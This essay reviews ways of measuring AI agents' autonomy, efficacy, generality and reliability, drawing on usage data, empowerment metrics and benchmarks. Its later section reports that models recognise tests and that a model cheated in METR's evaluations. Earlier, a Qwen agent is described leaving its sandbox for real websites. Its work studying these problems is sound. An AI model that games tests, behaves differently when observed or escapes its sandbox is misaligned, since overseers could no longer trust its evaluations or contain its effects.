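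Suppose an agent completes 55% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. It is at L3 if the pass mark is 80%, L4 if it is 65% and L5 if it is 50%. The level therefore means little without the pass mark, and the right pass mark depends on how much harm a failure would do.

The test also doesn't distinguish how autonomously an agent can work from how autonomously its developer lets it work. An agent running without human help will fail if it can't solve a problem, but also if its developer requires it to stop for approval. Running the test twice, once with the approval requirements and once without, would separate the two causes. Feng and colleagues propose the test as an early idea and report no results from it.

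### What usage records show

Companies that run agents can also see how much autonomy people give them in practice. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each *turn*, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 and then fell slightly.

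Turn length is a rough measure, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. Other figures show why no single number is enough:

- **Automatic approval.** New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.
- **Interruptions.** New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.
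- **Questions from the agent.** Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The first figure suggests that experienced users give the agent more autonomy, but the second suggests that they give it less. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step in advance and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more corrections however they were supervised.

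Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. It argues, among other things, that better models can't be the only cause of longer turns, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. That is reasonable, though a better model could also produce smooth growth if people take time to trust it.

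A comparison with METR's results is weaker evidence. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic points out, METR's figure is how long a person would take to do the task, while its own is how long the agent ran. If Claude did a five-hour task in 30 minutes, a 42-minute turn would contain about seven hours of human work. METR's figure also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most unsupervised work.

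Anthropic also analysed 998,481 *tool calls*, single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, probably in part because approving every step is impractical when there are many. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true shares may be lower. But some customers may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

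### The efficacy matrix

To grade efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine a system's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in:

| Kind of environment | No control (observes only) | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

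In a mediated environment, a system affects the real world only through people who act on its output. ChatGPT-3.5 operates in this kind of environment with constrained control, which puts it at E.2. Waymo's car is at E.4 because it acts on the physical world directly, but only in traffic.

A trading agent that only recommends trades belongs in the mediated row with the chatbot. One that executes trades itself is harder to place, because it acts without a person in between but doesn't handle physical objects. With intermediate control, it would be at E.3 in the mediated row and E.4 in the physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel faced a similar problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can operate other software directly, and rated it E.3. A separate row for direct digital action would be useful, since many agents now work this way.

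The levels are also somewhat arbitrary in structure. Among systems with at least constrained control, each step to the right or down the matrix adds one level. A program with complete control of a simulated city therefore gets the same level, E.3, as a robot with slight control over a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide whose weights may need to change, and suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of effects. Scale matters particularly for chatbots, because the matrix gives a chatbot with ten users the same level as one with a hundred million.

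### Empowerment: control measured in bits

For a more exact measure of control, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed as a general measure of how much an agent can influence what it later perceives. It uses *mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S), \qquad I(A; S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\, p(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

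Here $A$ is a sequence of actions of a chosen length, and $S$ is what the agent's sensors show afterwards. The term $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability of reading $s$ after actions $a$, and $p(s)$ is the probability of reading $s$ when the actions are unknown. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose among the available sequences.

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move one cell in four directions or stay put, and its sensors show its position. If it chooses each option a fifth of the time, each of the five possible final cells has a probability of 1/5. Each action leads to a certain cell, so one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. In a corridor, where the agent can only move two ways or stay put, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells on the open grid (3.7 bits) and five in the corridor (2.3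 bits).

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the result that when the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. When outcomes are uncertain, the number of reachable states is not enough. If the grid moved the agent at random regardless of its commands, the agent could still end up in any of five cells, but its empowerment would be zero.

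The maximum in the formula prevents redundant actions from distorting the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose all actions equally often, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

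Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment from 0.67 to 1 would correspond to comprehensive control. But Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, with no upper limit of 1, so the cutoffs mean little until someone specifies a maximum to divide by. If that maximum were the open grid's 2.32 bits, the agent in the corridor would score 1.58 / 2.32 = 0.68 and count as having comprehensive control.

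Klyubin and colleagues also deliberately count only effects that the agent can perceive. In their example, a person's ability to make a particular neuron fire without noticing adds nothing to that person's empowerment. This restriction makes sense for studying how animals' senses evolve, but it is a serious flaw in a measure of efficacy, because an agent that deletes a stranger's files affects the world just as much whether or not it sees the result.

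### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states that an agent on the web could reach, and two pages with different wording may describe the same state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA to deal with both problems. It converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar for similar meanings, then trains two neural networks on records of an agent's behaviour. One network represents the current state, either alone or together with the agent's action, and the other represents later states. Comparing their outputs gives two scores for how well a later state fits, one that takes the action into account and one that doesn't. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action matters:

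$$\text{Effective empowerment} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(\text{later state} \mid \text{state, action})}{P(\text{later state} \mid \text{state})}\right]$$

If one action leads to an administrator's page 80% of the time, but actions overall lead to it 40% of the time, each such case counts as $\log_2(0.8/0.4) = 1$ bit in the average.

Unlike Klyubin and colleagues' measure, this one doesn't take a maximum over the ways an agent could act, so it describes the control the agent exercises rather than the control available to it. An agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would score zero, however large the effect of its actions. The agents in these experiments varied their actions partly because they had different goals, so the estimates depend on which goals the testers chose.

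In small text-based games where the team could calculate the true values, EELMA's estimates followed them closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When the team reworded the descriptions in a grid game, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that treats each wording as a separate state. Agents that reasoned in writing before acting had higher effective empowerment than agents that didn't (0.19 bits versus 0.01 in the grid game) and also did better at the game.

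The results from more realistic tests are mixed. WebArena is a set of copied websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding a product's price range. Across four models, effective empowerment correlated strongly with performance on three of the four sites, at 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site. When the team pooled all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visits, reached 0.16 at most. The models included GPT-4o and o3, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

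Effective empowerment may be most useful for spotting important moments. In one experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average and an invalid one −0.11, although the method was given no information that passwords mattered. True values can't be negative, so the negative average also shows how large the approximation's errors can be.

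### Why many reachable states may not matter

Empowerment counts the distinguishable outcomes an agent can produce, regardless of their value. An agent that can set a screen to any of 1,000 colours has almost 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only leave a hospital's power on or switch it off has 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues noted that an animal able to produce a flash in the dark would gain empowerment whether or not the flash was useful. Song and colleagues make a similar point about salary negotiations, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

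In their own results, for example, smaller models scored higher than larger ones on a customer-service test where models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks. The smaller models invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages and raised their scores. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, a Qwen model failed most tasks but scored about as high as better models. In 40% of its attempts, it left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it found many new pages unrelated to its task.

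Qwen's score was a misleading measure of its ability, but the model did have access to the open internet. In 2026, AI agents affected real outside systems while being tested, so a score from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) does not set an upper limit on an agent's effects outside it.

Measuring efficacy properly would require weighting outcomes by importance, which is a value judgement that information theory can't provide. Anthropic's usage study made a crude attempt by having Claude rate each tool call from 1 to 10 for possible harm. Claude also rated autonomy, which separated how much was at stake from how independently the agent acted. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

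About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and so whether they had any effect. Rating efficacy from usage records therefore also requires information about what happened after the agent acted, which the model's supplier often doesn't have.

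## Could these measures be combined into a usable profile of agency?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a system a separate level on each of their four dimensions. They call the result an *agentic profile* and drew one for each of four systems. The last column below is a plain average, which they don't calculate.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
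| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 | 1.75 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 | 3.25 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 | 3.5 |

AlphaGo is as autonomous as Claude, but its moves affect nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 is as general as Claude, but only Claude can operate other software. A test of breadth alone would not measure this difference. Waymo's car is less general than either language model, yet its mistakes can injure people, and it has to balance safety, speed and passengers' comfort as traffic changes.

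Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned these levels by judgement, with a paragraph of reasons for each system and no tests. Some of the reasons fit the definitions poorly. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3, which requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, but write that it lacks the reasoning to do this when a goal is complex enough. They credit AlphaGo with "complete mastery" of its domain but give it E.1, the level for constrained control of a simulated environment, because it can't change the rules of Go. Another rater could reasonably have chosen GC.2 for ChatGPT-3.5 and E.2 or E.3 for AlphaGo, so a one-level difference between two systems means little.

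### One model in two deployments

Measurements could replace much of this judgement. Suppose a company uses the same language model in two ways. In the first, employees can only chat with it. In the second, it arranges their business trips, using email, calendars and a booking system, and it has standing permission to spend up to $300 per trip without asking. An evaluator could profile both systems in five steps:

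1. **Describe the system.** Record the model version, harness, tools, permissions and number of users.
2. **Measure generality.** Give both systems the same tests in many domains and count the domains in which each reaches a pass mark.
3. **Measure goal complexity.** Set tasks of increasing length, with constraints such as a budget, and run each task several times. Record the time horizon and how often the system breaks a rule.
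4. **Measure autonomy.** Find out how much help the system needs, what it may do without asking, and how often people step in during actual use.
5. **Measure efficacy.** List everything the system can change without a person, and rate each change for importance and reversibility.

The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Dimension | Chat only | With tools and permissions |
|---|---|---|
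| Generality | Passes in 14 of 20 domains | Passes in 15 of 20, because it can now run calculations |
| Goal complexity | 80% success on 10-minute tasks | 80% success on one-hour tasks, but goes over budget in 2% of them |
| Autonomy | The user starts every exchange and decides what to do with the answer | Asks only about costs above $300, and employees step in on one trip in 20 |
| Efficacy | Changes nothing unless a reader acts on its answer | Sends emails and buys tickets, some of them non-refundable |

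Generality hardly changes, because both systems use the same model. Goal complexity changes more, because many long tasks are impractical without tools. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. In the original tests, models wrote their fixes directly as text, and the best one, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the problems. Developers later gave models a terminal to search and edit files.

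Autonomy and efficacy change most, and a single setting can affect both. If the company lowers the spending limit to zero, the travel system has to ask before every purchase and can no longer buy anything by itself. No test of the underlying model would detect this change, so the profile describes the deployed system rather than the model.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise write that one model's profile may "vary hugely" with its environment and tools. They add that building a model into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its efficacy. They recommend reassessing each deployment regularly but leave open how much has to change before a system counts as a different agent. An evaluator can avoid that question in practice by repeating the affected measurements whenever the model, tools, permissions or user base changes.

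### What counts as part of the system?

An employee might copy the chatbot's commands into a terminal without reading them. The system then runs programs if we count the employee as part of it, but the software alone has no direct effect on anything.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency involves choices of this kind. They start from an account on which a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and argue that the system itself doesn't determine whether it meets them:

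- **It has a boundary.** When a person explores with a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **It is the source of its actions.** A causal model may or may not identify an agent, depending on which variables the researcher puts in.
- **It has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°.
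- **It adapts.** A fixed rule that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

They call a set of such choices a *reference frame* and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They don't settle how to choose a frame, but suggest preferring frames that help to predict or explain behaviour.

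If agency depends on a frame of reference, as Abel and colleagues argue, evaluators can still measure it. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and the police can enforce speed limits because everyone measures speed relative to the road. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but some frames suit a given purpose much better than others. A regulator could draw the agent's boundary around everything the supplier controls, including the harness, tools and default permissions, and treat the user as separate.

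The argument is a good reason not to compare profiles that draw the boundaries of the system differently. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which memory features counted as part of the system. A profile of one company's bare model is therefore little help in comparing it with another company's finished product.

### Why the levels should not be averaged

Consider two invented systems. A hospital pump adjusts a patient's drug dose by itself, and a chatbot tutors people in most academic subjects.

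| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug pump | A.4 | E.4 | GC.2 | G.1 | 2.75 |
| Tutor | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.4 | 2.75 |

The average of 2.75 does not show that the pump and the tutor need different safeguards. The pump can kill a patient before a nurse notices a mistake, so it needs constant monitoring and a way to override it, though it endangers only the patients connected to it. The tutor can do harm only if someone believes it, but it could spread the same error to a million students in dozens of subjects, so it needs checks across many subjects.

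The average also treats the levels as equally spaced, although they are only ranked. G.3 covers several unrelated domains, so it is arguably much more than one step above G.2. If G.3 counted as 5 instead of 3, Claude's average would rise from 3.25 to 3.75 and pass Waymo's 3.5, even though neither system had changed. The harmonic mean, which BIG-bench Extra Hard uses to penalise weaknesses, wouldn't help either, because low autonomy or efficacy isn't a weakness.

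Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still average an excellent score. Instead, they treat safety as a limit that an agent must not breach. The same approach would work for profiles. For example, a regulator could require an emergency override for any system that reaches both A.4 and E.4.

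### Does success repeat?

If runs are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will complete it eight times in a row only about 43% of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). For a benchmark with many tasks, the result also depends on how the failures are distributed across the tasks.

| How an average of 90% comes about | Share of tasks completed in all eight runs |
|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 43% |
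| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

If runs are independent, 43% is the lowest possible figure, and real agents usually exceed it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single run and 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the 25% would have been about 2%.

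Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 office tasks 20 times each. In one task, an employee asks to join the onboarding courses they haven't taken yet. The agent has to find the missing courses, add only those, and leave the request open until the employee has finished them. A program then checks the company's simulated records, and the agent gets no credit if they are wrong, even if it reports that everything is done.

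| Model | Average over single runs | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so it could do most of them, but not reliably. Opus 5 was much more predictable, since it succeeded on every attempt at nearly half of the tasks.

Models with almost the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. On *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had success rates of 58.9% and 59.4%, but Qwen succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of the tasks and Gemini on 42.5%. For ten of the 12 models tested, more than half of the steps omitted in failed runs were ones the model carried out in another run of the same task.

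Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly, although accuracy had risen a lot. Models coped well with technical faults such as failed connections, but many still did worse when the same request came in different words. The study used only two benchmarks, one of them with just 26 tasks, so its trend is less certain than its method. Its measure of consistent outcomes is:

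$$C = \text{average over tasks of } (2p - 1)^2$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. The measure is 0 when $p$ is 50% and 0.64 when $p$ is 90%. It is 1 both when the agent always succeeds and when it always fails, so it is useful only alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable without supervision. A profile should therefore state the share of tasks the system completes in every run as well as its average success rate, especially at high levels of autonomy.

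### Can the tests be trusted?

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. It might ask for approval more often than it does in ordinary use, and so appear less autonomous than it is. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and often identified their exact purpose.

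*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six models tested, the probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The result shows that models contain information about whether they are being tested, but not that they act on it. The probe may also be responding to differences in wording between the two sets of prompts.

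An agent can also pursue a high score instead of the task itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's tests. METR observed that the model reasoned about the test environment and was substantially aware of its own situation. METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so open, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. A later model with far less visible misbehaviour could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, nobody can rule this out by testing a model before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Records of actual use are therefore an important check on a profile, though they also have gaps.

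Agent benchmarks also contain mistakes, and a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. On those 26 tasks, agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better than on the full set.

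Even a benchmark without errors may test the wrong things for a particular user. For *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Jonathan Rystrøm and colleagues screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with the help of a language model. They looked for realistic tasks that form a whole process, relevance to government work, and figures for cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria, partly because the team deliberately described an ideal without considering whether anyone could build such a test. A programming benchmark is not defective just because it leaves out government tasks such as processing benefit claims.

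Officials spend most of their time on administration and coordination and only a little on discretionary decisions, so a profile that tested decisions alone would miss most of the job. None of the four dimensions shows whether an agent treats some groups of people worse than others, which is also a serious gap.

### Would published scores help oversight or set a target?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want profiles to help regulators match oversight to the system. An agent at A.1 may need only periodic reviews, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring. Without such distinctions, they argue, the same rules would burden harmless systems and leave gaps in the oversight of dangerous ones. Published profiles would also help buyers, who could see when two products built on the same model have very different permissions.

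Developers already compete on benchmark scores, so there is a danger that they will treat a higher level of autonomy as an achievement and remove approval steps to reach it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't generally regard full autonomy as a desirable goal, because people lose control of the system.

If higher levels of autonomy bring stricter rules, developers have an incentive to understate how autonomous their systems are. A company could add an approval button that users click without reading the request, then claim a lower level. Records of how quickly users approve requests, and how often they refuse, would help expose this.

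Targets can also do good. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and safety had improved noticeably in recent models, and they suggest that developers had deliberately worked on both. It therefore makes sense to encourage competition on reliability and on keeping to rules, but to publish autonomy and efficacy as unranked descriptions. Companies could still boast about autonomy, but keeping the levels secret wouldn't prevent that and would leave regulators and buyers less informed.

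Someone other than the developer should check the profile, though this can be difficult. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
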